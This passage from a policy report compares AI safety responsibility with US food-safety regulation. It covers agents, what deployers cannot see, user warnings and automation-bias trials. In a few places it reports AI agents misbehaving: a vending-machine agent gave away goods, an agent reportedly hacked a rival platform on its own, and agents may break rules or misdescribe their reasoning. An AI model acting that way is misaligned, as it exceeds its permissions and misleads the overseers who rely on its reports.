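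### Agents and the tools they use

An ordinary chatbot produces text or images, and a person decides what to do with them. An agent takes actions itself. Its user sets a goal, but as Reed and colleagues explain, the agent chooses how to pursue it, which may include making payments or recruiting other AI systems.

Suppose the clinic replaces its summariser with an agent that also orders repeat prescriptions. The base model may be no more likely to invent an allergy, but an invented allergy could now change a patient's medicine before any doctor reads it. The clinic increased the risk by letting the model order prescriptions. Agents therefore move more of the responsibility for safety to the deployer, even when the developer has changed nothing.

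*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a 2025 trial in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine in the company's offices. Claude lost money by selling metal cubes below cost and giving discounts to employees who asked. Anthropic repeated the trial with better models and oversight tools, including a second AI agent as chief executive, and the results in its offices improved substantially. But at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

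The system did well with users at Anthropic's office but badly with those at the newspaper, so Anthropic's trial was a poor guide to how it would perform there. The losses were small, and these were experiments, but a clinic could make the same mistake by trusting a test done at a different hospital.

A deployer could have prevented the biggest losses without improving the model. A payment card with a $50 limit caps spending even if the model ignores an instruction to stay within that amount. The clinic could let its agent draft prescriptions but have the pharmacy system reject any without a doctor's signature. Such limits are especially valuable because agents may break rules that get in the way of their goals. Reed and colleagues cite a July 2026 report in The Times that an OpenAI agent had hacked a rival platform by itself.

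However, strict limits make the agent less useful. If a doctor has to approve every step, the agent offers the clinic little more than the summariser it replaced. A sensible compromise is to require approval for actions that could do serious harm or are hard to reverse, such as changing a medicine, and let the agent book appointments on its own.

### What deployers can't see

The clinic usually cannot inspect the base model. Even if the model is open-weight, the software around it may remain hidden, as Neumann and Singh (2026) point out in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*. The clinic can test the tool's output, but if it finds a fault, it may not be able to tell whether the model, the fine-tuning or the connection to the records caused it.

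Those tests can also go out of date. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can replace it with a new version, and the 300 checked summaries are then evidence about a product the clinic no longer uses. The new version may be better on average but worse at reading the clinic's scanned notes. The clinic should keep its test cases and rerun them after each update, but it can only do that if someone tells it the model has changed. It could ask for advance notice in its contract, though a small clinic may not have the bargaining power to get it.

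Other faults appear only when parts work together. Neumann and Singh use the term "cascade" for effects that build up from one part to the next. Their example is a hypothetical mental-health chatbot for employees. A worker writes that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds the worker's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, another company's software classifies the situation as a crisis, and a language model writes a response suited to one. The worker was having a stressful day, but ends up with a formal report on file. Each part might pass its own test, because the database found relevant messages and the model responded properly to what it received.

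Neumann and Singh want auditors to examine these interactions as well as the separate parts. The deployer is well placed to help because it can run the whole system on realistic cases, but it will struggle to explain a failure without information from the other companies. Agents make this harder because they can choose tools while they work, so the combination that fails may be one nobody has tested.

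Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) use the term "accountability horizon" for the point in a supply chain beyond which a participant can't see who is involved or what they do. The clinic knows its software supplier and may know which base model the supplier uses, but it probably doesn't know who labelled the training data or which other firms process its requests. It can't ask a firm it doesn't know about to fix a fault.

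The developer also has a limited view of the supply chain, since it may know about its direct customers but not the clinics they supply. Reed and colleagues cite an argument that a company can properly be accountable only if it both knows about a risk and can control it. In the clinic example, the developer may know that its model tends to overlook the middle of long documents, while the clinic controls whether doctors read the full notes, so neither has both the knowledge and the control. Commercial confidentiality can keep companies from passing knowledge of a risk down the chain, and sometimes the company that created the risk hasn't noticed it.

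Many deployers also lack the expertise to use the information they do have. *Why AI safety has to live wherever AI is deployed* (2026), an essay by a cybersecurity practitioner, reports second-hand that 70 per cent of banking firms use agents, but fewer than 12 per cent describe their governance strategy as well defined and resourced. Clinics are unlikely to be doing better, since most have less money than banks and less experience of managing risky software. The essay argues that every organisation using AI needs some safety expertise of its own. It cites American guidance from 2011 under which banks had to manage the risks of the financial models they used, including those built by others, though small banks could use simpler controls.

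A small clinic can't hire a team to do this, but it could still do a good deal if its suppliers gave it better information, as Icelandic poultry producers did once they knew from tests which meat to freeze. For example, a developer that found its model unreliable on long documents could tell the software firm, which could tell the clinic to check the longest summaries by hand.

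## What cooks do with safety instructions

Advice to check the longest summaries by hand helps only if someone at the clinic follows it. American food safety has depended for decades on cooks following similar advice. Heat kills Salmonella, so a cook can make contaminated chicken safe by heating it to 165°F (74°C) all the way through and keeping its raw juices off other food. US courts adopted this reasoning, and their rulings limited what regulators could demand of slaughterhouses. Filmed experiments have since shown that a well-timed message can change one thing a cook does, often by a lot, but that cooks still make other mistakes.

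### The cook in court

In June 1971, the American Public Health Association asked the Department of Agriculture to put a warning on raw meat and poultry. It argued that the official stamp, "U.S. Inspected for Wholesomeness", misled shoppers because inspectors did not look for Salmonella. An inspector might examine more than 10,000 birds a day, too many to check each one under a microscope. The association later drafted a label advising buyers to refrigerate the product, cook it adequately, keep other food away from it, and wash hands and equipment afterwards.

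The department refused. It first objected that other foods also carried Salmonella, so a label on meat alone would be unfair. It then argued that the problem was best handled "at the consumer level" and that public education would work better than labels.

The association sued and lost. The D.C. Circuit's decision in *American Public Health Association v. Butz* (1974) depended on the legal meaning of "adulterated". If people have added a harmful substance to meat, the meat is adulterated if the substance may injure health. If the substance was already there, the meat is adulterated only if it contains enough of the substance to ordinarily injure health. The majority put Salmonella in the second group and decided that it did not meet the test, because "American housewives and cooks normally are not ignorant or stupid" and their cooking does not ordinarily make people ill.

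Judge Spottswood Robinson dissented, pointing out that this was a factual claim that the association disputed and no trial had examined. A study for the government had found that most people barely knew Salmonella existed, and more than two million Americans a year were catching it.

Both sides had a point. By current estimates, chicken causes roughly 240,000 foodborne Salmonella illnesses a year in a country that raises 9.4 billion broilers, or about one illness for every 39,000 birds. That rate is low partly because of the work of slaughterhouses and because many birds never carried the bacterium, but across so many meals it still means a lot of sick people.

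The same reasoning protected Supreme Beef, a company that ground beef. It had failed two rounds of Salmonella tests, with 47 and then 20.8 per cent of samples positive against a limit of 7.5 per cent. It was heading for a third failure when FSIS moved to withdraw its inspectors, without whom the plant could not legally sell its meat. Supreme blamed the beef trimmings it bought from others. The Fifth Circuit held in *Supreme Beef Processors, Inc. v. United States Dept. of Agriculture* (2001) that the law covered conditions inside the plant but not the state of the meat when it arrived.

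The department replied that grinding spreads Salmonella from infected meat to clean meat inside the plant. The judges rejected this too. They reasoned that normal cooking destroys Salmonella, so spreading it does not make meat injurious to health, and they cited the sentence about housewives in support. A belief about what happens in kitchens therefore weakened a control two steps earlier in the chain. The judges also noted that the D.C. Circuit had described Salmonella as an adulterant in shrimp.

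### Why E. coli is different

Thorough cooking also kills E. coli O157:H7, a strain that can cause kidney failure. Yet in a September 1994 speech, recounted in Food Safety News' *Looking back in time*, FSIS head Michael Taylor announced that the agency considered raw ground beef containing the strain adulterated. He argued that people often eat ground beef rare or even raw. Meatingplace's *USDA Adulteration Provision*, a trade-press comment, conceded that his argument might have merit but called it arbitrary to condemn all contaminated ground beef regardless of how people handled it.

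Industry groups sued to stop the department from testing 5,000 samples of ground beef. Delmont and Krizner (1994) report in *Ground Beef Test to Have Day in Court* that the groups claimed testing would lead shoppers to expect safer beef and cook it less carefully. The worry is reasonable, but the stamp may already have had that effect. In the Butz case, the association had offered evidence that many shoppers thought the government had checked stamped meat for Salmonella. In *Texas Food Industry Ass'n v. Espy* (1994), the US District Court for the Western District of Texas ruled for the department, and FSIS later extended the policy to six more groups of E. coli.

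Industry groups had also sued to stop cooking instructions. In *Texas Food Industry Ass'n v. United States Department of Agriculture* (1993), the same Texas judge blocked a plan to put safe-handling labels on meat. He later ordered the department to pay $163,083 towards the challengers' legal costs, according to Supermarket News. The labels eventually appeared, and packages of raw poultry now carry safe-handling instructions much like those the association wanted in 1971.

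The two bacteria differ in legal status largely because of what officials and judges believed about cooks. Researchers can check such beliefs by watching people cook.

### Filming people in test kitchens

From 2017 to 2019, researchers from the research institute RTI International and North Carolina State University ran three experiments for FSIS in test kitchens with cameras. In each, they gave a safety message to about half of the participants, chosen at random.

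| What people cooked | Safety message | What the researchers measured | Without message | With message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey burgers (383 people) | Three-minute video just before cooking | Used a thermometer | 34% | 75% |
| Chicken thighs (300 people) | Emails before the visit | Did not wash the raw chicken | 39% | 93% |
| Frozen stuffed chicken (403 people) | News segment in the waiting room | Used a thermometer | 77% | 88% |

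FSIS's *Food Safety Consumer Research Project* (2018) describes the first experiment. The researchers spiked the turkey with a harmless virus to trace where it went. Just over 60 per cent of participants owned a thermometer, but most people who hadn't seen the video didn't use the one in the test kitchen. Those who had seen it also placed the thermometer correctly more often, inserting it through the side of the burger into the centre in 52 per cent of attempts, compared with 23 per cent without the video.

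The video did not mention handwashing. In both groups, people tried to wash their hands about a third of the times they needed to, and they did it correctly no more than 2 per cent of the time. The standard is demanding, since it requires 20 seconds of rubbing with soap and drying with a clean, single-use towel. Most people washed for less than 20 seconds, which probably still removes some bacteria. Even so, 48 per cent of participants in the control group got the virus on the spice containers, and 5 per cent got it on the lettuce for a salad. The lettuce is eaten raw, so cooking the burger properly does not protect someone who eats the salad.

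For the second experiment, researchers recruited people who usually washed raw poultry, a habit that can spread bacteria to the sink and from there to other food. FSIS's *Food Safety Consumer Research Project* (2019) reports that their appointment emails included instructions not to wash the chicken, to use separate cutting boards, and to clean hands and surfaces properly. The instruction about washing chicken persuaded nearly everyone, but the one about cleaning had no visible effect on handwashing.

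Washing the chicken may not have been the main problem. In the control group, the lettuce was contaminated in 26 per cent of cases where the cook washed the chicken and 31 per cent where the cook didn't, according to *Observational Study of the Impact of a Food Safety Intervention* (2022). The cooks chose whether to wash the chicken, so those who did may have differed in other ways from those who didn't.

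A fairer test compares everyone who received the emails with everyone who didn't. On the published counts, about 16 per cent of salads were contaminated in the first group and about 28 per cent in the second, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The emails seem to have helped, perhaps because their readers were less likely to use the same board for chicken and salad. But 16 per cent is still a poor result for people who had received each message twice.

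### Chicken that looks cooked

Instructions matter most for raw products that look cooked. Frozen breaded stuffed chicken, such as chicken Kiev or cordon bleu, contains raw chicken but usually looks ready to eat because the manufacturer has heated it enough to brown the crumbs.

Investigators have linked raw breaded stuffed chicken products to 14 Salmonella outbreaks and about 200 illnesses since 1998, according to PoultryMed's *USDA protects consumers from Salmonella in raw breaded stuffed chicken*. That is only about eight recorded illnesses a year, though most people who catch Salmonella are never counted in an outbreak investigation. FSIS was more concerned that the products kept causing outbreaks out of proportion to how much of them people eat.

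The government first tried better instructions, and since 2006 manufacturers have had to print cooking instructions that they have tested. *Food Safety Consumer Research Project* (Cates, Shumaker and colleagues, 2020) describes the third experiment, which used a packet modelled on one from the shops. The packet had the word "RAW", a warning not to use a microwave, and a picture of a thermometer in a chicken breast. Almost all participants said they had read the instructions, but 11 per cent thought the chicken was already fully cooked, and 72 per cent said they would buy it for children to prepare.

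The good packet probably explains why thermometer use was so high even without the news segment. About 70 per cent of participants had not recently cooked this kind of product, which gave them a reason to read the instructions. Participants also cooked frozen corn for a side salad. Its packet also gave a temperature of 165°F, but in a line at the bottom that didn't mention a thermometer, and only eight of 401 people used one to check the corn. The wording may not fully explain this, because people are also more used to cooking corn.

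Cates and colleagues concluded that the news segment had no statistically significant effect, but their own counts don't support the p-value they give. Cooks used a thermometer in 150 of 196 kitchens without the segment and 180 of 205 with it. The published p-value of 0.5538 would mean that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large more than half the time, but the chi-squared test the researchers say they used gives about 0.003 for those counts. The published value is probably a mistake, and the full report repeats it without explanation.

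It is still unclear whether the segment worked. Only 81 of the 205 people in the treatment group remembered seeing it, and many had been looking at their phones. Of those who remembered it, 90 per cent used a thermometer, but so did about 86 per cent of the others. Perhaps the segment influenced people who then forgot it, or the two groups happened to differ in some other way.

### A limit for one product

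By 2024, FSIS had decided that labels and public education had failed for raw breaded stuffed chicken. In *Salmonella Not Ready-To-Eat Breaded Stuffed Chicken Products* (2024), it declared these products adulterated if they contained at least 1 CFU of Salmonella per gram. Inspectors would test the raw chicken before the factory stuffed and breaded it, and the factory could not use a batch that failed.

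Industry groups objected that the courts had already settled the matter in Butz and Supreme Beef. FSIS replied that Salmonella in these products is partly an added substance, because processing moves it from places such as the skin into muscle, where healthy birds don't normally have it. It also relied on a 1980 case about mercury in swordfish, in which the court held that if people had added some of a toxin, the law should treat all of it as added. That argument could apply to much of the cut and ground chicken sold, so the industry had reason to resist it.

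In its other answer, FSIS accepted the reasoning in Butz but disputed the facts. It argued that even if the Salmonella was there naturally, it ordinarily injures health in this product because ordinary cooks often don't prepare it properly. No court had considered the evidence about how people cook the product. This is the stronger argument because it addresses the question that Robinson had wanted decided at trial.

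FSIS has not yet enforced the limit. Testing was due to begin on 1 May 2025, but in April the agency postponed the start to 3 November and also withdrew its wider proposal for raw poultry. FSIS's *Delayed Verification Sampling of Not Ready-to-Eat Breaded Stuffed Chicken Products* (2025) then announced a further delay in December, with no new date. The agency cited false positives. With the method it had planned to use, chicken with 0.9 CFU per gram had a 75 per cent chance of failing, and chicken with 0.5 had a 40 per cent chance.

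The "false" positives do contain Salmonella, only less than the legal limit, though a manufacturer could fairly complain about losing a batch that met that limit. FSIS could instead act only on results well above 1 CFU per gram, which would spare most legal batches but miss some illegal ones.

Consumer Reports' *USDA Letter on NRTE Breaded Stuffed Chicken* (11 June 2026) disputes the agency's reason. It points out that the 2024 decision had named a commercial test kit as accurate at this level. Officials had since said in meetings that the kit was inaccurate but had not released data to show it. Consumer Reports asked for the data by 29 June. More than a year after the original start date, the product's safety still depended mainly on cooks, even though FSIS had singled it out because cooks so often prepare it incorrectly.

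### From the test kitchen to the home

People use thermometers less when nobody is filming them cook. In the third experiment, 77 per cent of the control group used a thermometer on the stuffed chicken. But 28 per cent of all participants did not report owning one, and only 38 per cent of the owners, or 27 per cent of all participants, said they typically used it for frozen chicken at home. Lack of concern doesn't explain the gap, since 87 per cent called a thermometer very or somewhat important for frozen chicken.

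*Barriers to Using a Food Thermometer When Cooking Poultry at Home* (2017), a national survey of 1,504 grocery shoppers, found even lower use. About 62 per cent owned a thermometer, and 26 per cent of those owners used it for chicken breasts or other parts, which is roughly one in six of all shoppers surveyed. For whole turkeys, 73 per cent of owners used it. People seem willing to check a large bird they rarely cook, but not an ordinary weekday dinner.

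The test kitchen also left fewer chances for error, because the researchers supplied a thermometer and preheated the oven, and every participant used the oven. In a Centers for Disease Control and Prevention survey, 54 per cent of people who cooked frozen stuffed chicken used other appliances instead of, or as well as, an oven, and 29 per cent used microwaves, according to Food Safety News' *CDC study finds that many consumers fail to cook raw frozen stuffed chicken products properly* (2022). Some microwaves may be too weak to cook the chicken through.

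Most people who judge chicken by time or colour instead of using a thermometer probably cook it for long enough. Using a thermometer doesn't guarantee safety. Of the 84 final readings the cameras captured for the first chicken breast, 17 per cent were below 160°F. Some of those cooks may have put the chicken back in the oven, but the film doesn't show how many.

The experiments also measured behaviour only soon after the message, so they don't show whether it lasted. FSIS can't show every cook a video before every meal, and only the packet can reach the cook each time. The stuffed chicken results show that a clear packet can get most people to check the temperature, at least when the product is unfamiliar and a thermometer is within reach. Handwashing is much harder to change because the cook has to remember it many times while preparing a single meal. Reducing the Salmonella in raw chicken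 would also protect households where nobody reads the packet, and less would spread from the cook's hands to the salad.

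## What users do with warnings and advice

AI companies also give users safety instructions, asking them to check important answers, heed disclaimers, supervise automated work and follow the terms of use. In recent experiments, many people accepted wrong answers from AI, including doctors trained to question it, and general warnings made little difference. People do better when checking is easy, but no tool yet lets users check an AI's answer as easily as a food thermometer lets cooks check chicken.

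### What companies ask of users

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) require people to check ChatGPT's answers for accuracy before using or sharing them. The terms also forbid using an answer about a person to make medical or other important decisions about that person. Read literally, the second rule would bar a parent from acting on ChatGPT's advice about a child's rash. Anthropic tells users in its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) not to rely on any answer without independently confirming it, and makes them responsible for every action the AI takes for them.

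Both documents apply to individual customers, but the doctor in the clinic example uses a tool that her employer bought under a business contract, so she may never see any terms.

| What companies ask | What the user needs to know | Why that is difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Check important answers | Which answers are likely to be wrong, and where to find a reliable source | Right and wrong answers can sound equally confident |
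| Heed disclaimers | Whether this particular answer is doubtful | The same warning often appears with every answer |
| Supervise automated work | What the agent has done, and which steps are hard to undo | The agent may work faster than anyone can follow |
| Follow the terms of use | What the terms forbid, and how that applies to the task | The terms are long and cover thousands of different uses |

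Asking an agent to explain itself doesn't solve the supervision problem. Reed and colleagues warn that a language model will give a plausible account of its reasoning that may have nothing to do with how it reached the decision.

### People given wrong advice

Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people logic puzzles designed to make a wrong answer seem obvious. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to answer some puzzles correctly and give confident wrong answers to others. Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*, reports the scores from the first of three experiments. Participants without the chatbot solved about 46 per cent of the puzzles. Those with access to it solved 71 per cent when its answer was right and about 31 per cent when its answer was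 wrong. Participants who opened the chat followed its wrong advice about 80 per cent of the time.

In the third experiment, half of the participants earned 20 cents for a correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. This raised the share of wrong advice that people rejected from 20 to 42 per cent. Few real users get such feedback. A doctor who relies on a summary that omits an allergy may not learn of the omission for months, if ever.

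Following the chatbot may have been reasonable. Right answers raised scores by 25 percentage points and wrong ones lowered them by 15. On those figures, a chatbot would help on average if it were right more than about 38 per cent of the time. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) accepts that deferring to AI may be rational in well-defined tasks where it is more accurate than people. But the average is a poor guide when one mistake can do far more harm than a correct answer does good.

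An accurate model may also fail to help. In an Oxford trial by Bean and colleagues, about 1,300 people used language models to decide what was wrong in medical scenarios and what to do, and did far worse than the models alone. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) report in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* that the participants also did no better than people using their ordinary resources. They think people can do worse than the models alone because of how person and model interact. For example, a patient may leave out an important symptom because they don't know it matters, and telling them to check the answer wouldn't help much.

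Professionals also follow wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included training in evaluating AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70 per cent did so, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. This group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1 per cent of cases, compared with 90.5 per cent for the group given error-free advice.

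Since only half the cases contained errors, the drop on those cases may have been nearly 30 percentage points. However, every doctor in the trial could use ChatGPT, so the results don't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

Experience offers some protection against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82.3 and 45.5 per cent correctly. Even good advice may do little for beginners. Solan (2026), in *Study*, reports a randomised trial in which misleading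 AI explanations made junior medical students less accurate, while correct ones brought no significant improvement.

Expert review can still work well. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5 per cent of answers from AMIE, a medical AI system. The true rate may be higher, because this figure counts only the hallucinations they noticed. The cardiologists usually caught them, and cardiologists working with AMIE made fewer errors overall. One cardiologist, for example, noticed that AMIE had described a heart abnormality that the scan results didn't explicitly mention.

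In the experiments with planted errors, 30 to 50 per cent of the suggestions in the affected groups were wrong, a much higher rate than a clinic would tolerate from a real product. These experiments are good evidence that people miss errors, but they don't measure how much harm AI advice does in ordinary use. Rarer errors would cause fewer mistakes, though users who have seen hundreds of good answers may be less likely to notice a bad one.

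### Do disclaimers change what people do?

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) report the best test of a real chatbot's warning in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*. They asked 186 medical students to choose between two diagnoses in each of three cases, then showed them advice, attributed to ChatGPT, supporting the other diagnosis. A randomly chosen group also saw a prominent warning: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Students changed their diagnosis 15.9 per cent of the time with the warning and 15.3 per cent without it.

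The trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Its confidence interval includes a halving and a doubling of the odds that a student would change the diagnosis. The students also gave the advice only about half as much weight as people usually give an adviser, so the warning had little trust to reduce. The warning might have more effect on people like Shaw and Nave's participants, who followed most of the wrong advice they saw.

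Some evidence suggests that a disclaimer can help. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) describes an experiment in which 400 people answered questions from a law school entrance exam and estimated the number of objects in pictures. They answered once alone and again after seeing advice from a language model. On the exam questions, a reminder to verify the advice raised the rate at which people rejected bad advice from 44 to 56 per cent, without making them reject more good advice. The reminder didn't significantly improve their scores, and it didn't help them judge the advice on the estimation questions.

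The researchers compared how well people told good advice from bad under three interventions. They measured this once for the exam questions and under three scoring rules for the estimates, making twelve comparisons in all. Only the disclaimer on the exam questions gave a significant result (p = 0.04), and chance could easily produce one such result in twelve. The researchers also expect people to start ignoring a fixed disclaimer after seeing it many times.

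People's own reports of whether a warning influenced them aren't reliable. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, asked 52 people to rate a disclaimer's influence from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.26 for a banner above the text and 3.12 for text with no disclaimer, so people reported almost as much influence from a warning they hadn't seen. Some participants took the disclaimers as a sign of honesty, which could make a warning counterproductive, but this was a very small survey.

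More specific help seems to work better. In their review, Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects, while descriptions of where a system tends to fail helped people catch errors in three kinds of task. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested other features of answers on 308 people. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but people relied less on wrong answers that came with sources. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources make answers easier to check, while an explanation may only make an answer feel complete.

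A note that the summariser often misses allergies in scanned letters would therefore probably help the doctor more than a note that AI can make mistakes.

Chatbots have largely stopped giving even the general warning when they answer medical questions. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and early 2025. The share of answers stating that the model was not a medical professional and could not replace one fell from 26.3 per cent for 2022 models to 0.97 per cent for 2025 models.

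The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers also didn't count advice to see a doctor, which is arguably more useful than a statement about the model's qualifications. They sent their questions through the companies' programming interfaces, so they would have missed any fixed warning on a chatbot's web page.

The study also reports that the share of answers about medical images with a disclaimer fell from 19.6 per cent in 2023 to 1.05 per cent in 2025, but the second figure looks wrong. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash still gave a disclaimer for 68.8 per cent of chest X-rays and about 26 per cent of mammograms and skin images. Including its results would bring the average for the four 2025 models to about 10 per cent. The decline for written questions is clear, but losing disclaimers may not matter much if general warnings barely change what people do.

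### Why a thermometer is easier

A thermometer gives a cook a reading within seconds, and the cook doesn't have to know anything about Salmonella to use it. To check a half-page summary properly, the doctor has to read the full notes, which is the work the clinic bought the summariser to avoid. If the notes take nine minutes to read and the summary takes one, reading both takes a minute longer than reading the notes alone.

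*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, cites evidence that users defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify independently. For example, a doctor might check an AI-generated allergy list, which takes seconds, but trust the summary of a complicated ten-year illness without checking it.

Some AI output is much easier to check. A programmer can run tests on a piece of code, and a lawyer can look up whether a cited case exists. The software firm could make the summariser's output easier to check by linking each statement to the line in the notes that supports it. The doctor could then click once to check whether an allergy was invented, though links wouldn't reveal an allergy that the summary had left out.

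Cooking also has the advantage of removing the hazard. Enough heat kills every type of Salmonella in the chicken, even if the cook never measures the temperature or knows the meat was contaminated. No single action by a user removes every type of AI error. Looking up a source can expose an invented quotation but not a missing fact. A second model may catch the first one's errors, but it may also repeat an error that both learned from the same data.

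Users are especially unlikely to notice a bias that is spread over many answers. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes an experiment at a public hospital in Sichuan, where researchers gave randomly chosen patients access to a chatbot before their appointments. The researchers thought the model's safety training, which made it cautious about medicines, might tilt its advice towards diagnostic tests. Each suggestion could look sensible on its own. The chatbot prominently reminded patients that it did not replace a doctor, but they couldn't learn from this reminder which way its advice leaned.

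### Vulnerable and malicious users

Companies write their warnings for a careful adult who wants a correct answer and has the time and ability to check it. The doctor is usually such a user, but she may skip the check at the end of a long day. Checking answers often can't protect minors and people in distress, because the harm may come from their relationship with the chatbot rather than from a factual error.

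Character.AI, which offers chatbots as companions, has faced lawsuits over the deaths of minors who used them. The lawsuits alone don't prove that the chatbots caused the deaths. But a child who has come to depend on a chatbot is in a poor position to supervise it, whatever the terms of use require.

People may also tell an AI companion things they would tell nobody else. If the company that runs it is sold, those conversations could pass to a new owner, and even a careful user can do little about that after sharing them.

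Age limits are a partial answer. OpenAI accepts users from the age of 13, with a parent's permission until 18, while Anthropic requires its consumer users to be at least 18. Users can lie about their age when they register, so these rules need a working age check, which adults in distress would still pass. Sharma and colleagues also found that disclaimers had become rare on mental health questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo had included them in 80.7 per cent of its answers to such questions, but of the four 2025 models, only Gemini 2.0 Flash still included any. Telling someone in crisis that the chatbot isn't a doctor may not help much, but a product can also offer a helpline or end a harmful role-play.

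Malicious users understand warnings and ignore them. Terms of use still have some value, because they give the company grounds to close an account. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* sets rules for all users and says that the company's staff monitor use to enforce them. Staff can't monitor the use of a model running on somebody's own computer.

The victims of misuse are often not users. The women whose photographs people altered with Grok need not have used the chatbot themselves, and people who receive a fraudulent email don't see the disclaimer that the AI system gave the sender with the text. Reed and colleagues use the term "recipients" for people who are affected by an AI system's actions but had no part in producing them. The clinic's patients are also recipients, even when everyone involved means well. Reed and colleagues also warn that an agent may put its user's aims ahead of other people's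 interests, so it can satisfy its user and still harm others.

Cooks usually eat what they cook or serve it to people they care about, so they have a strong reason to follow the instructions. But an AI user who makes a fake nude image of a stranger bears none of the harm.

### The case for user responsibility

It still makes sense to hold users responsible for some of what they do with AI, because the user is often the only person who knows what an answer is for. A novelist and a poisoner may ask the same question about an untraceable drug, and a developer that sees only the question can't tell them apart. If the developer refuses both, the novelist loses a useful tool because of what someone else might do.

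Users also know the stakes. A wrong date may not matter in a pub quiz but could lose a court case, and a developer can't set the right amount of checking for both. A lawyer can decide how much checking her case needs. She knows which facts the other side is likely to dispute, so she can check those more carefully than a general-purpose safeguard would.

Moving this judgement to the company reduces users' privacy. The company has to examine people's conversations, and perhaps keep a history of them, to work out what they intend. Under its consumer terms, Anthropic may use conversations flagged for safety review to train its models, even if the user has opted out of training. That may help it improve its safeguards, but someone who asks about an overdose because they are worried about a friend might reasonably not want the conversation kept for that purpose.

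Adults may prefer to take some risks themselves. A person with a rare disease might want a chatbot's speculative ideas to discuss with a specialist, knowing that most will be wrong. A company that suppressed every uncertain answer would protect careless users but withhold ideas this person wants.

These arguments are strongest for choices that users control, such as whom to target or whether to open the source before acting on an answer. They are much weaker for faults that users have no practical way to notice. It would be fair to blame the doctor for prescribing penicillin without opening the allergy list, but much less fair to blame her for missing an invented diagnosis that she could have caught only by reading 40 pages of notes in a ten-minute appointment.

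## What each approach costs and who pays

A developer pays to fix the model, whereas checking 40 pages of notes takes up a doctor's time. For Salmonella, economists estimate that keeping broilers nearly free of it costs about two cents per kilogram of meat. The benefits probably exceed that, although the margin depends on how one values deaths and product recalls. Much less is known about the cost of clearing Salmonella from a country where it is common. By a simple calculation, fixing an AI fault at its source is the better option when many products share it, but a few realistic changes to the assumptions reverse this result.

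### Finland: the price of staying clean

*Costs of two alternative Salmonella control policies in Finnish broiler production* (Kangas, Lyytikäinen and colleagues, 2007) compared Finland's national programme with the EU's legal minimum in 2000. The minimum covered only breeding birds and hatcheries, and required action only when Enteritidis or Typhimurium was found. Finland also tested every broiler flock before slaughter and meat at cutting plants, acted on all types of Salmonella, and required meat from infected flocks to be heat-treated.

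The Finnish programme cost €990,400 that year, or about €0.02 per kilogram of broiler meat. This was seven times the cost of control under the EU minimum. The researchers used a model of how Salmonella spreads to estimate how much illness Finland would have had under the minimum, and concluded that illness would have cost 33 times as much as under the Finnish programme. Their published totals for the cost of illness, €1,698,700 under the minimum and €60,680 under the Finnish programme, give a ratio of 28. The figure of 33 may be an average of the ratios from many simulation runs.

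About €1.4 million of the larger total is the value of premature deaths, which the model predicted at roughly one a year. Excluding deaths and product recalls, the programme returned a median of €0.23 for each extra euro spent. Including both, the median return was €4.00, with a 90 per cent range of €0.04 to €21.25, and the benefits exceeded the costs in 71 per cent of simulation runs.

Leaving out deaths would make little sense, and the study also omitted long-term illnesses such as arthritis. Counting those would have favoured the programme. But the result depends heavily on about one death a year in a hypothetical scenario, and even more on the number and cost of recalls. Avoiding a recall mainly benefits the companies that sell chicken, and industry paid 98 per cent of the programme's cost, so it recovered some of what it spent.

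These figures come from a country that already had very little Salmonella. Only 26 of Finland's 2,669 broiler flocks tested positive in 2000, yet freezing and heat-treating their meat cost €596,000, about 60 per cent of the budget. That is roughly €23,000 per infected flock. If 24 per cent of the flocks had been infected, as in the EU survey of 2005–06, treatment at that price would have cost about €15 million a year. The benefit from preventing illness would also have been larger, so the programme might still have paid for itself. Kangas and colleagues warn that the ratio would probably be different in a country with more infection, partly because Finland had already controlled Salmonella in feed for decades.

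### Denmark: paying for the clean-up

Denmark started with widespread infection. From 1994 to 1999, its government spent $26.5 million on controlling Salmonella in broilers and laying hens, according to Wegener and colleagues. More than half of this went to farmers as compensation for destroyed birds. The figure leaves out the industry's own spending and the first years of the broiler programme. By the early 2000s, the two poultry programmes cost about $4.2 million a year to run. The pig programme cost $14 million a year at first and $8.5 million later.

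Wegener and colleagues estimated that Salmonella control in Denmark cost a total of $14.1 million in 2001, although their separate figures for poultry and pigs add up to $12.7 million. They also estimated that Salmonella illness cost the country $15.5 million that year and would have cost $41 million without the control programmes. The programmes therefore saved $25.5 million, or about $11 million after subtracting the cost of control.

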